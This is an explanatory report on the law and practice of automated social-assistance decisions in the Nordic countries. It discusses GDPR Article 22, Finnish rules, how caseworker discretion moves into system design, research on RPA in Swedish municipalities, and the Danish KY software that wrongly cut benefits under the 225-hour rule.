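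Danish authorities first consider what kind of rule applies. In its guidance, the Danish Ombudsman accepts automation in principle where the criteria are purely objective, meaning the law fixes in advance which facts matter and what follows from them. If a question has no clear yes or no answer, an authority should not normally automate it. Where the law requires discretion, the process must allow someone to exercise it.

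Danish lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 requires anything more. Borgerrådgiveren's *Egen drift-undersøgelse af Beskæftigelses- og Integrationsforvaltningens anvendelse af automatiserede afgørelser mv* (2025), an inquiry by Copenhagen's municipal ombudsman into automatic letters from KY, sets out the positions. The legal scholar Hanne Marie Motzfeldt argues that a statute letting a municipality stop a benefit is sufficient authority, even if it doesn't mention software. The Danish Institute for Human Rights considers the point unsettled and argues that fully automated decisions should require a basis in statute.

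The article's wording allows either reading, since "authorised" could refer to the decision or to making it automatically. But a public authority needs a legal basis for every decision that binds a citizen, including those its staff make by hand. If that basis also satisfies Article 22, the authorisation requirement adds nothing in the public sector, and only the safeguards requirement has any effect. This supports the Institute's position. In support of Motzfeldt's, the safeguards may matter most to the person concerned, and a general permission to automate would not improve them.

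The Danish Ministry of Justice has taken a third position, which avoids the dispute. It holds that Article 22 does not apply to a purely mathematical calculation from given facts, because nobody is evaluating the person. Copenhagen's employment administration used similar reasoning to defend its fully automated decisions, which it said followed objective criteria such as age. This did not satisfy Borgerrådgiveren, who thought there should be no doubt about the legal basis for decisions that affected people's livelihoods. He recommended that the city ask the Danish data protection authority.

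### What the EU Court decided in SCHUFA

The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score that SCHUFA had calculated to predict whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

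The ruling is relevant to the Swedish towns where a social worker approves the software's proposal. If staff accept nearly every proposal without looking into the case, it is harder to argue that a human made the decision. Staff would need the authority, time and information to depart from the proposal. The comparison is limited because a municipality is responsible for both the calculation and the approval, so it cannot refer the applicant to another organisation as the bank could.

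SCHUFA's score was also clearly profiling, so the Court did not have to decide whether Article 22 covers a fixed calculation of rent and income. The ruling did not settle the Danish dispute either. It left the German court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring.

### Finland

Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, did rule on the authority to automate when she criticised the tax administration's automated decisions in November 2019. She found that the decisions lacked the precise statutory basis that the Finnish constitution requires for exercising public power, and that the law did not make clear which official was answerable for them. *Automatiskt beslutsfattande* (2021), a presentation by Kommunförbundet, the Finnish association of municipalities, lists the tax case and statements by parliament's constitutional law committee from 2017 and 2019 among the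 reasons for new legislation.

The Finnish government then proposed general rules for the whole public administration. *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande* describes them as the national legal basis that the GDPR presupposes for automated individual decisions. The government thus treated express legal authority as necessary, as the Danish Institute for Human Rights does. The rules took effect in May 2023.

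Finland's rules are more specific than Sweden's. The new chapter in Finland's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* covers decisions that follow processing rules laid down in advance and that no human reviews and approves. The authority must work out beforehand which circumstances call for individual consideration. Software may decide a matter if no such circumstances arise, or if an official has already assessed them. Sweden's government chose not to tie its amendment to any particular technology, and the Swedish provision does not mention fixed rules.

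Under the Finnish test, a municipality would have to identify the circumstances in a renewal that need individual consideration, such as a child's expensive new diet, before it switched the program on.

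## What happens to judgment when the law becomes rules

The circumstances that will need individual consideration in a social assistance case are hard to list in advance. The Swedish statute uses terms such as "reasonable" and "special reasons", and almost anything in a household's life can affect how they apply. A computer program needs amounts and conditions instead, so someone has to decide how to handle each judgment that caseworkers used to make.

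### Where the discretion sits

The national norm leaves caseworkers little to judge, since it adds 3,820 kronor for an eight-year-old in every municipality. Costs outside the norm require more judgment. Helsingborg's guidelines for its staff, *Riktlinjer för ekonomiskt bistånd* (2025), list housing and household electricity first among these costs, so a caseworker has to judge whether even an ordinary rent is reasonable. For spectacles or dental care, the caseworker also has to consider whether the applicant needs them now and whether a cheaper option would do.

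Deciding whether someone is doing enough to find work can be harder still. *A safety net for all?* (Bergmark and Stranz, 2023) compared how caseworkers decided invented cases. In one, a 22-year-old man gave up his job for a six-month holiday and came home ten days ago without money. He has registered as unemployed, so a program that checked only his registration would count him as doing enough to find work. In another, a mother of two small children has chosen to work part-time. Whether that is enough depends on what she could earn, how her children are doing and how strictly the caseworker interprets the duty to support oneself.

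Children's interests can affect any of these questions, but human caseworkers have often overlooked them. Socialstyrelsen, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, concluded that the great majority of municipalities did not apply a child perspective throughout their handling of social assistance. Upplands Väsby, a municipality north of Stockholm, instructs its staff to see a person's problems in relation to their whole social environment, which seems hard to express in code.

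There is a serious case for less discretion. Bergmark and Stranz cite earlier research showing that outcomes vary between municipalities and between caseworkers in the same office, partly depending on the caseworker's gender, experience and opinions about social assistance. A program would at least treat two identical applications identically. Bergmark and Stranz give three reasons why discretion has survived. People's needs are too varied for any set of rules, municipalities want to take account of local conditions, and caseworkers may ignore detailed rules in complicated cases, which makes their practice harder to oversee.

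### One expense, handled in four ways

Suppose a man receives social assistance and his son lives with the boy's mother in another town. The father normally visits twice a month, and a return ticket costs 450 kronor. In October the son has an operation and his father visits four times, which costs 1,800 kronor. The national norm does not cover the trips, so a caseworker would have to decide how many visits are reasonable, whether the father could take a cheaper bus, whether the mother could share the cost and what the visits mean to the boy.

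The municipality could turn the judgment into a rule and have the program pay for two trips a month. Whoever chooses that number exercises the discretion once, for every parent. Parents then know what they will get, and nobody gets more because their caseworker is sympathetic, but the operation doesn't affect the amount either.

The program could instead stop when a parent claims more than two trips and hand the case to a caseworker, who would then consider the father's October claim individually. The designer still uses judgment in setting that condition, by deciding that nobody needs to look at a parent who claims two trips or fewer. Trelleborg's program worked roughly like this when it stopped for a significant change. If the threshold is too low, caseworkers receive so many applications that the software saves them little work.

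Another option is to rely on the first human assessment. In January a caseworker talks to the father, decides that 900 kronor a month is reasonable and enters the amount, which the program then adds to every renewal. This is an individual judgment, but the caseworker could not have known about the operation. Finland's rules allow software to build on an official's earlier assessment, which leaves open how long that assessment can be relied on.

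Finally, the process can leave the judgment out. If the online form has no field for visits to a child and the program adds up only the usual items, the father gets no travel money. The municipality may not record a refusal either, because he never formally asked. He can write to a caseworker if he knows that he is allowed to. *The distant, the capable and trustworthy, and the digitally skilled* (Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino, 2025) studies the roles that automated social assistance creates for clients. A father who does not fit the roles in its title would be the most likely to go without the money.

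| Where the judgment goes | Travel money in October |
|---|---|
| Rule: two trips a month | 900 kronor |
| Hand-off: program stops at more than two trips | What the caseworker finds reasonable, up to 1,800 kronor |
| First assessment: fixed amount since January | 900 kronor, unless he reports the change and someone reassesses it |
| Out of the process: no field on the form | 0 kronor |

Municipalities can fail to exercise judgment even without software. When Sweden made its national norm compulsory in 1998, the norm covered fewer items than the earlier recommended standard, and municipalities were supposed to assess people's actual needs for the rest. Bergmark and Stranz report that, according to a 2007 follow-up by Socialstyrelsen, an overwhelming majority of municipalities did not make these assessments. In most cases, neither local political decisions nor local guidelines reflected the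 change. A municipality that automates by copying what its caseworkers do, as Trelleborg did when it filmed one at work, may copy such omissions too.

### The Danish doctrine on required judgment

Danish administrative law restricts rules like the two-trip rule. Lawyers call the problem *skøn under regel*, roughly "putting discretion under a rule". When a statute requires an authority to judge each case individually, the authority may not adopt a fixed rule that prevents it from doing so. It may write guidelines, which it needs in order to treat people equally across thousands of cases. A guideline may say that two visits a month are normally reasonable if the caseworker still considers whether a given month is different, but it may not set an absolute limit of two.

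The doctrine's reach depends on the statute. If parliament has set a fixed criterion, such as an age limit, the authority has no discretion to preserve. If the statute leaves some choice but the authority handles many similar cases, equal treatment and efficiency may justify firmer rules. Individual judgment carries more weight where the statute requires the authority to consider a particular person's needs.

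The doctrine is older than these systems and applies just as much to an office memo or a habit, but software makes it easier to break by accident. A caseworker who reads "normally two visits" understands that there are exceptions. Svensson (2019) explains in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* that a program needs an exact rule for every step, so designers usually hand exceptions off to a human. In a Danish system, that hand-off may be what makes the guideline lawful. The Danish Ombudsman applies the same principle to automation, advising that someone must be able to exercise discretion where the law requires it.

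In the father's case, the rule and the amount fixed in January would both be defensible starting points if he could take his October expenses to someone with the authority to make an exception. A form with no field for the trips would be much harder to defend, because it would have the same effect as a limit of zero, even though nobody had adopted a rule against paying for them.

### From caseworkers to system designers

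The political scientist Michael Lipsky called public employees such as teachers, police officers and caseworkers "street-level bureaucrats" when they make policy in practice through their decisions about individuals. In *From street-level to system-level bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed this work in two Dutch agencies, which handled student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials decided cases themselves. Later, they followed questions on a screen, and the computer calculated much of the answer. Eventually, the computer handled nearly every case from beginning to end, and the remaining officials mostly helped the public or dealt with exceptions.

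In Bovens and Zouridis's account, the discretion moved to the people who designed the system. System analysts and programmers now interpreted the statute once, in advance, for everyone. This worried them for constitutional reasons. A designer who misreads "reasonable" affects every applicant, whereas a caseworker who misreads it affects only her own clients, who can at least argue with her. No legislature has voted on the designer's interpretation, and few people outside the agency know about it. According to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, Zouridis and colleagues suggested in 2020 that more automation could end discretion in decision-making altogether.

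The account fits student grants better than social assistance, because a grant depends mainly on facts such as age, enrolment and income. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen cite Petersen and colleagues, who argued that discretion in social work is collaborative and can't be translated into machine-readable rules. Swedish municipalities have mostly stopped at the screen stage, where a program proposes a decision and a caseworker approves it. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026), a study of Finnish social assistance, examines guidelines alongside computer systems because both shape individual assessment.

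Legislators can move discretion too. In a bill that proposed limits on support above the norm, the Swedish Government also proposed two conditions for applicants. People whose illness limits their ability to work would have to supply a medical certificate, and people who live in a sublet home could get help with housing costs only if the sublet had the necessary consent or permission. Both conditions are easier to program than a caseworker's impression of someone's health or housing. A doctor then makes most of the judgment about the illness, and the municipality checks that the certificate exists.

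### 800 cases in four municipalities

*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) compares decisions in 800 cases from four medium-sized Swedish municipalities, half from before the municipalities introduced this kind of software (RPA) and half from after. It reports that about one in ten Swedish municipalities was using RPA for social assistance.

The software provided decision support. Stockholm University's project description, *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, describes a robot that takes over part of the investigation and submits a proposal, which social workers may review. The results therefore provide little evidence about automated decisions like Trelleborg's.

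Stranz and colleagues found that RPA could relieve social workers of some administration but that individual assessments still needed a human. Assessments became far less generous after RPA was introduced, especially for requests outside the national norm, and making such a request strongly predicted refusal. But the use of RPA support was not significantly related to whether applicants qualified for assistance.

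The last two results can both be true, because qualifying for assistance is different from getting a generous amount. If the father applies for 9,000 kronor, including his train tickets, and the municipality grants him 7,200 without them, he has qualified, but for a less generous amount.

The use of RPA also varied with applicants' country of birth, age and time on assistance. Germundsson and Stranz found this in a second paper on 800 applications in four municipalities, which Stockholm University's *Nora Germundsson* summarises on a page about her research. This variation makes it harder to compare applications with and without RPA. If municipalities use RPA more often for long-term recipients with stable finances, those recipients' results may differ for reasons unrelated to RPA.

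The lack of a statistical relation also does not rule out an indirect effect. Suppose a municipality makes its guidelines stricter so that the program can apply them, and caseworkers then use them for every application. Decisions would become less generous whether or not the program was used. Comparing applications with and without RPA would show no difference, even though the program led to the stricter guidelines.

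Decisions in these four municipalities differed between the two periods, but the study cannot establish why. The municipalities may have changed other things at the same time, and the study had no comparison group of municipalities without RPA.

### Why decisions may have become less generous

Germundsson and Stranz attribute the change to how municipalities reorganised their work when they introduced RPA, which they think conflicted with the principle of individual judgment. The less generous decisions affected financially vulnerable groups most. In group interviews that Germundsson, Stranz and Bergmark held in four municipalities, caseworkers described organisational adjustments and a more instrumental approach to clients' situations. If caseworkers start to treat a request mainly as something to check against a list, one would expect generosity to fall most for unusual expenses, as it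 did.

*Automatiseringens mångsidiga påverkan på försörjningsstöd* (Lagerlöf and Reuterberg, 2023), a student thesis, describes the program Gothenburg uses for renewals. The program compares each renewal with the information on file and, if everything matches, notifies a caseworker that the municipality can pay. The caseworker checks this and approves the payment. The program cannot refuse an application or approve only part of it, so it passes those cases on. If the software in the four municipalities had the same limits, humans made all the decisions to refuse the extra costs, and the software could have reduced generosity only by changing how those people worked.

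The decline could also be part of a longer trend. Bergmark and Stranz used three surveys, from 1994, 2003–04 and 2018, in which 1,337 caseworkers decided the same invented cases, with incomes and expenses adjusted to 2018 prices. Overall generosity fell considerably, and differences between caseworkers' assessments grew despite national and local attempts to reduce them. Because the cases stayed the same, a change in who applied for assistance cannot explain the result. However, the surveys covered different places. The 2003–04 survey covered only the northern Stockholm area, while the 2018 survey added every district in the three largest cities. Sveriges Stadsmissioner's *Fattigdomsrapporten 2025* (2025), a report by charities that give food to people in poverty, also describes assistance as increasingly hard to get, though these charities mainly meet people whom the system has failed.

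Most of this decline came before Swedish municipalities had any such software, so automation cannot have caused that part. But the long trend is a poor explanation for a large, sudden fall. The Stockholm project planned to compare a period of two to three months with one about a year earlier. If the final data cover periods that far apart, a decline spread over 25 years would account for only a small part of a change that Stranz and colleagues call "far less generous". The trend would explain more if the periods were further apart, or if generosity was already falling unusually fast in these municipalities.

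The applications may also have differed. An online form with a question about "other expenses" could prompt people to request things they would never have mentioned on paper. Municipalities would then refuse more requests, even if caseworkers were no stricter. The project planned to measure generosity against a standard norm. This should help with the problem for ordinary living costs, but less so for unusual ones, which have no standard amount.

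Reorganisation seems the most likely of these explanations. It fits both the caseworkers' accounts and the fact that the fall was concentrated in requests outside the norm, which depend most on individual judgment. But the evidence is indirect. A stronger study would follow similar municipalities without RPA over the same months, or give caseworkers Bergmark and Stranz's invented cases before and after the software arrived. From January 2027, researchers will also have to separate any effect of the software from that of the new statutory limits on support above the norm.

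### What staff say about their own judgment

Interview studies appear to reach conflicting conclusions. Svensson (2019), in *Automatisering*, interviewed managers, project leaders and caseworkers in selected municipalities. She concluded that automation could increase efficiency and free resources, but carried significant risks of eroding social work practice. Her argument about exact rules suggests how this might happen. A municipality has to standardise its process before automating it, and someone then has to notice the cases that don't fit the standard.

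Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, by contrast, found that digitalisation in Trelleborg had a positive effect on discretionary practice, mainly in terms of ethical, democratic and professional values. In the framework they used, professional values include better information and better decisions, but also faster decisions and lower costs. One of the problems that technology is meant to solve in this category is that "discretion is costly and inefficient". A municipality can therefore score well on professional values while its caseworkers exercise less judgment, which is what Svensson feared.

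So the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Svensson asked what might happen to social work, while Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen classified the aims and effects that people in one municipality described. Neither study included recipients, and both involved people or organisations with a stake in the matter. Svensson's *Tekniken är den enkla biten* was partly funded by Akademikerförbundet SSR, the union whose chief economist had complained about Trelleborg. The union wanted the research because its members were worried. Everyone Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed in Trelleborg worked in or governed the organisation that had invented the model.

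Svensson's later material is more mixed. In slides from Lund University (2023), she lists among caseworkers' experiences feeling more secure in their discretion and meeting clients more often. She also notes that automation brings new administrative tasks and "simplifies and reduces" social work. Caseworkers may well feel more secure because the rules are clearer, but that does not show whether the father would get his train tickets.

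*'It Is Always an Individual Assessment'* describes a municipality elsewhere in which caseworkers opposed automation despite their managers' ambitions. The study raises concerns about who would be accountable for exercising public authority, and about whether clients would still get help to support themselves and take part in society. In her 2025 doctoral thesis, Germundsson argues that before the work was automated, politicians and officials had already begun to describe social assistance as a matter of finding out what a person is entitled to, and that this description made simple if-then rules look suitable. Many municipalities never assessed the items removed from the norm in 1998. This gives her argument some support, since they narrowed their assessments long before they had robots.

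### What happens to the time saved

Managers often defend automation by saying that it gives caseworkers more time for clients. In 2021, researchers interviewed 17 managers and staff in two Swedish municipalities with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants each. One used software that proposed decisions, while the other's software mostly transferred applications into the caseworkers' system. The municipalities wanted to save time for different reasons, either to put more effort into getting people into work or to build better relationships with clients. Staff handled more applications or spent more time with clients, but they did not think the quality of social assistance itself had improved.

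Lipsky's work suggests why extra time may not lead to better assessments. Managers can count applications far more easily than they can measure the value of a conversation, and a service that becomes more available tends to attract more demand. Caseworkers may then spend the extra time on more cases and give each person no more attention than before.

Extra meetings help with individual assessment only if what the client says can affect the decision about money. The father might tell a job coach about his son's operation, and the coach might sympathise and move their next appointment. But the father will still be 900 kronor short in October unless the coach also tells the person who decides about the train tickets, or the program can take in the information.

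## How Danish software cut benefits without a lawful decision

In Denmark, the job centre's assessment of a recipient did reach KY, the software that calculated the benefit, as a code with a start date and an end date. Some people who were too ill to work lost money because the end date had passed. Others lost money because KY reduced their payments before any caseworker had made a decision. Both faults concerned the 225-hour rule, the work requirement for long-term recipients of cash benefits.

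The Danish Ombudsman examined the benefit cuts in his opinion *Borgere blev trukket i kontanthjælp på grund af mangler ved it-system* (2023). He relied partly on an audit published in April 2023, which the labour market agency STAR had commissioned from the firm BDO.

### The rule and the two offices that applied it

The rule took effect in October 2016 and applied once someone had received benefits for a total of at least a year within three years. It required 225 hours of unsubsidised work in 12 months, or about six weeks of full-time work. In 2023, an unmarried person who didn't meet the requirement lost 1,090 kroner a month on the highest rate and 544 on a lower rate. If both spouses received benefits, one of them could lose the whole benefit.

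People were exempt if their capacity for work was so limited that they could not get a job on the ordinary labour market. The municipality had to judge this individually, based on what the person could manage at the time rather than on whether an employer was likely to hire them. Illness, parental leave and four other grounds only extended the 12-month period in which a person could complete the required hours.

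The job centre met the recipient, decided on exemptions and recorded them in its own system, which passed them on to KY. The benefits office decided on payments. It had to warn the recipient six months before a possible cut, send a hearing letter at least a month before the cut, and then make a decision. KY sent the warning and the hearing letter automatically. For the decision, it created a task for a caseworker in the benefits office, who had to write and send the decision letter.

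Information flowed badly in the other direction, from the benefits office to the job centre. Hedensted Kommune's *Notat om fokusrevision på 225-timers reglen* (2023), a note by a municipality in Jutland that took part in the audit, reports that it was much harder for the offices to work together because KY and the job centre's system didn't communicate. Before KY, some municipalities had a data link that showed job centre staff how many hours a recipient had worked and whether the benefits office had sent a warning. Recipients could follow their own count of hours on a public website. KY came without either function. The law required the job centre to advise people about the rule at every meeting after a warning, but the auditors found that it had paid special attention to this in only about 40 per cent of the cases with a warning, mainly because job centre staff didn't know a warning had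 been sent.

### An end date that nobody had decided on

The first fault began with STAR's own requirement that job centres enter an end date when they registered an exemption. Staff often entered one without considering whether there would be grounds for cutting the person's benefit from that day. For example, an invented recipient, Lene, is 50, unmarried and on the highest rate. She had already gone 12 months without work when her exemption began.

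1. In January 2021 a job centre caseworker finds that Lene's chronic pain keeps her from ordinary work and exempts her. The system demands an end date, so the caseworker enters 31 December and intends to look at the case again before then.
2. The job centre's system sends the exemption and its end date to KY.
3. In mid-November, about six weeks before the exemption runs out, KY sends a hearing letter. It tells Lene that the municipality intends to cut her benefit from January and asks for any relevant information.
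4. Lene knows that she is exempt, assumes that the letter is a mistake or doesn't understand it, and does not reply.
5. Nobody at the job centre has looked at the case again, so the end date stands. A caseworker in the benefits office sees an expired exemption, no hours and no reply, and decides to cut the benefit by about 1,000 kroner a month.

Lene's health has not changed. The job centre exempted her based on an assessment, but the exemption ended because the caseworker had to enter a date to save the form.

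A human made the final decision in this example, as in the cases the Ombudsman describes, and it was still wrong. The caseworker could have asked the job centre whether Lene had recovered, but many offices had no routine for asking. In the audit, municipalities had documented a check of the recipient's details in 51 of the 123 cases with a hearing letter. Only three of the 20 audited municipalities had a routine for reminding job centre caseworkers that an exemption was about to expire. Someone had considered whether to continue the exemption in only 40 per cent of the 87 cases where one had expired.

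Even a caseworker who did check might have found little useful information. In 37 per cent of the exemptions, the job centre had given a standard reason, such as that the citizen had "barriers in the form of health and language". A colleague could not tell from this what was wrong with the person or whether it was likely to pass.

The hearing letter should have given Lene a chance to correct the mistake. Instead, the software sent it automatically, based on a date no one had considered, and Lene had to answer it to keep money that was already hers. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Status i 225-timerssagen om uretmæssig nedsættelse af hjælpen til ugifte* (2022), a letter from the employment ministry to parliament, reports STAR's view that this was contrary to the intention of the law. A municipality was not supposed to send hearing letters to people who were exempt at the time. Although Lene didn't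 reply, the municipality still had a duty to have reliable information, and people too ill to work are probably among those least likely to answer a long official letter.

### A cut before the decision

The second fault came at the last step. KY created a task for making the decision, but if the information in the system pointed to a cut, KY reduced the benefit whether or not anyone had completed that task.

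Suppose Lene replies to the hearing letter this time and encloses a statement from her doctor. KY creates the task, but the caseworker is behind with her work and does not open it. In January Lene receives about 1,000 kroner less. Nobody has read the doctor's statement, and she gets no letter explaining the cut or how to appeal.

Even a caseworker who handled the task promptly could be too late to make a decision before the payment changed. Municipalities told the auditors that KY did not create the task until the start of the month in which the cut took effect. The auditors thought this was probably because KY waited for wage data up to the last day, so that it would count all the hours a person had worked. The task also appeared among other recalculation tasks and was hard to pick out.

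STAR's director, Jens Erik Zebis, wrote to KL, the association of Danish municipalities, in January 2023 that a cut is valid only if the municipality has first issued a decision to the person concerned (*Anmodning om redegørelse for systemunderstøttelsen af 225-timersreglen*, 2023). A system that can cut benefits without one may therefore amount to "unlawful system support". The municipalities had to repay the money on their own initiative. Even Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, the legal scholar who takes a relatively permissive view of automated decisions under Article 22, said that a decision does not exist if the citizen has not received a decision letter, the municipal news service DK Nyt reported.

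This makes the second fault different in law from the first, where Lene received a decision that was wrong in substance. In the second example she received no decision, so the cut would have been invalid even if she had been fit and had not worked an hour. In practice, KY had made an automated decision, which nobody had intended. The municipalities had reserved that step for a caseworker, but the design of the hand-off made the caseworker unnecessary.

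### What the auditors found in 300 cases

BDO reviewed 15 cases in each of 20 municipalities and interviewed staff and managers. It concluded that municipalities struggled to administer the rule lawfully and identified 11 significant types of error, five of which had major consequences for payments and legal protection. Some errors came from missing entries or from manual routines that staff had not followed, and others came from the way KY supported the rules.

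Of the 300 people, 142 had had their benefit cut. In nearly 16 per cent of these cases, or about 22, there was no decision letter. These cases came from 11 of the 20 municipalities. In one municipality, 70 per cent of the cuts had no letter, while in the other nine the auditors found no missing letters. Each municipality had very few cases, but since all of them used KY, the differences suggest that a lawful result depended on how well staff kept up with their tasks.

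The auditors separately found 28 cases with wrongful cuts, mostly because an exemption or a ground for extending the 12 months was missing or had run out. A few people had worked enough hours, but the calculation had left out some of those hours. Some hearing letters listed enough hours and then stated that there were too few. In 34 per cent of the relevant cases, the six-month warning was late or missing. The municipalities should then have postponed the cut, but only a few did. Other people received a hearing letter three or four years after the warning, because exemptions and extensions had moved the date and KY still relied on the old warning.

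The auditors deliberately selected people who had been exempt or had lost money, and cases in which the data seemed contradictory, so these percentages do not describe recipients in general. They also noted that much of KY worked well, especially for people who received benefits continuously and had no exemptions or extensions. Like Trelleborg's program, KY worked best for people whose circumstances stayed the same. Under this rule, though, people with complicated histories were often those the exemption was meant to protect.

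The auditors found complaints to the caseworker in only two of the cases where benefits were cut, although several of the people affected must have believed they were exempt.

### How much of it was due to KY

Three sets of figures describe the wrongful cuts. They cover different groups and periods, and some people may appear in more than one.

| Who lost money | Period | Number | Amount, kroner |
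|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried people who were exempt | October 2016 to May 2022 | About 5,700 cases | About 19 million |
| Married people who appeared to be exempt | Identified in April 2023 | 234 people in 73 municipalities | 1.8 million |
| People cut without a decision | While municipalities used KY | 500 to 1,000 people | About 13 million |

The problem in the first row is the best known, but KY can account for only part of it. The first municipality began using parts of KY in June 2020, and the last ones joined in November 2021. STAR first noticed the problem in figures from October 2019, eight months before any municipality used KY. According to *Uoverensstemmelse i data vedr. 225-timersreglen* (Madsen, 2020), a letter from STAR to all municipalities, the register listed people in most municipalities as both exempt and having had their benefits cut.

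According to the Ombudsman's opinion, the compulsory end dates and KY's automatic letters were reportedly the main cause of the errors that STAR found in late 2020. KY's letters cannot explain the errors in the 2019 data, but the end dates may have had the same effect through the older system, KMD Aktiv, because it also automated much of the process and KY largely carried this automation over. KMD Aktiv also had its own problems. A ministry note, *Fejl i forbindelse med it-implementeringen af kontanthjælpsloftet og 225-timersreglen* (2017), lists faulty warning letters in June 2016, before the rule took effect.

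No published figure divides the 5,700 cases between the two systems. If municipalities had switched to KY evenly over the rollout, the average municipality would have used it for about 15 of the 68 months. If errors had also occurred at a steady rate, KY would account for roughly a fifth of the cases. The share could be higher if KY's letters made the problem worse. It could be lower because some of KY's errors may be missing from the 19 million. In its letter, the ministry treats KY's letters as a separate problem, which STAR learned of only in March 2022, and asks the municipalities to look for further cases.

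Local habits also affected how often people lost money while the register listed them as exempt. In an answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the employment minister, Peter Hummelgaard, estimated how many unmarried people this had happened to between 2018 and 2020. The national figure was about 3,000 of the 34,400 people whose benefits were cut, or 9 per cent. In Copenhagen it was 40 of 3,311, about 1 per cent, and in Hedensted 90 of 256, or 35 per cent.

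Another version of Hedensted Kommune's note, *Notat om fokusrevision på 225-timers reglen*, attributes errors to backdated exemptions rather than to end dates or automatic letters. For example, a medical report might arrive in May showing that someone had been unable to work since February. The job centre would then backdate the exemption, but the money already withheld was not automatically repaid.

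An overlap in the register did not always mean a wrongful cut. *Oversigt med forenklet gengivelse af kommunernes redegørelser*, the ministry's table of what the municipalities reported, shows that Ringsted, on Zealand, found 188 people who were both exempt and cut. It repaid 81 of them and concluded that the other 107 were not owed anything. The register could also miss wrongful cuts like Lene's. Once her exemption had expired, the data showed no exemption and a reduced benefit, which looked consistent.

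KL's *Opfølgning på fejl i administrationen af 225-timersreglen* (2023) acknowledges that KY caused the errors in the third row of the table. After checking every cut made in KY, 15 of the 98 municipalities found that they had made a decision in every case. The others had repaid money for just over 3,100 months of benefit. KL estimated that cuts without a decision affected about 5 per cent of the 13,600 people whose benefits the municipalities had cut under the rule while using KY. That is well below the auditors' 16 per cent. The way the auditors picked their cases would lead one to expect a gap, but KL's figure also relies on municipalities checking their own work.

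Thirteen million kroner over 3,100 months is about 4,200 a month, around four times the maximum an unmarried person could lose, so much of the money was probably owed to couples in which one spouse had lost the whole benefit. The municipalities had to repay these people whether or not they met the work requirement, so the figure doesn't show how many of them would have kept their benefit if a caseworker had considered the case.

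For the 5,700 cases involving exempt people, the average repayment was about 3,300 kroner, or roughly three months of the cut, but some people lost far more. In a speech to a parliamentary committee, *Samråd F om administrationen af 225-timersreglen den 9. februar kl. 13-14* (2022), the employment minister described a man named Preben, who had wrongly lost about 1,000 kroner a month for almost three years, nearly 34,000 kroner in total. A social worker at a drop-in centre discovered the error, which must have begun before KY was introduced.

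### Who accepted the blame

Hummelgaard held the municipalities responsible. In June 2022 he told Folketinget that nothing in the legislation increased the risk of error. He said the rule required discretion so that municipalities would take account of the individual, and that the rules had not caused the IT problem. Each municipality is legally responsible for the systems it uses. But the compulsory end date came from STAR, which answers to the minister, so the central government had helped to create the first fault even if the statute had not.

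The municipalities were responsible for software they had not designed and did not always understand. Hedensted admitted that before the audit there was much it did not know, particularly about how the IT systems worked together. It learned only later that KY could cut a benefit while the task of deciding was still open. Staff who believed an unfinished task would delay the payment had no reason to hurry the decision.

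KOMBIT accepted responsibility for the second fault. Zebis had asked KL whether KY made similar cuts elsewhere and why the task did not block the payment. Mandøe (2023) replied for KL in *Opfølgning på systemunderstøttelse af 225-timersreglen*, passing on KOMBIT's explanation that this was a design error which extensive testing had not revealed. KOMBIT did not believe that such cuts occurred anywhere else in KY. Mandøe did not explain why the designers had left the task non-blocking. Charlotte Aakerlund, KOMBIT's business manager, told reporters that the process "should not have been approved".

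Mandøe also defended automation in general, arguing that it prevents human errors and so protects people's rights. That is plausible for adding up hours but less convincing for the exemptions, where automated letters spread the effects of a human error, an end date set without thought.

The auditors thought the best remedy was to stop the automatic cuts. Aakerlund replied that pausing the automation was unrealistic because the 225-hour rule was too complex for caseworkers to administer by hand. She had a point about the calculation, which covered a moving 12-month period that could be extended on six grounds. But KY could in principle have kept calculating and sending letters but left the payment unchanged until a caseworker had made a decision. KOMBIT later chose such a design, so the obstacle was probably the time needed to rebuild and test the system.

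KL partly blamed the rule itself, which it called one of the most complicated to interpret and administer, and very hard for recipients to understand. KOMBIT had asked STAR and the appeals board Ankestyrelsen for precise answers on several points of law, and the last answer arrived in mid-May 2023, almost three years after the first municipality started using KY. A caseworker can handle an unclear provision one case at a time, but the programmers needed an answer before they could finish the software. These uncertainties weaken Hummelgaard's claim that the legislation did not add to the risk, but they don't explain why KY cut benefits while the decision was still pending.

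### The Ombudsman's opinion

The Ombudsman opened his inquiry on his own initiative on 23 June 2022, after press coverage. He obtained statements from the ministry and STAR, with contributions from KL and KOMBIT. He also heard from Guldborgsund, Vejen and a third municipality, which his opinion calls Frederiksberg in one place and Frederikssund in another. According to the ministry, the municipalities' answers confirmed what the auditors had described.

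In his opinion of 11 June 2023, the Ombudsman found it worrying that a large number of people had wrongly lost part of their benefits. The number and nature of the errors raised "serious questions" about whether anyone had done enough to ensure that KY would support lawful administration of the rule before it went into operation. One question was how the automated steps and the manual casework had to work together for the process to be lawful. He also agreed with STAR that it was risky to design a system that could reduce a benefit without anyone sending a decision.

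The Ombudsman's wording was milder than the government's. STAR had referred to unlawful system support, and the minister had called cuts without a decision "unlawful administration". The Ombudsman shared the authorities' concern about the errors, but he did not formally conclude that KY had been unlawful or that the municipalities had started using it too early.

He then closed the case. During his inquiry the authorities, KL and KOMBIT had themselves begun to correct the errors and had planned further measures, and the ministry and STAR would follow up. He thought the audit could help them adapt KY, improve the routines and correct the mishandled cases, so continuing his own investigation could hardly speed up finding and repairing the faults. He said he would keep following the matter and, in individual cases, pay special attention to whether errors came from KY.

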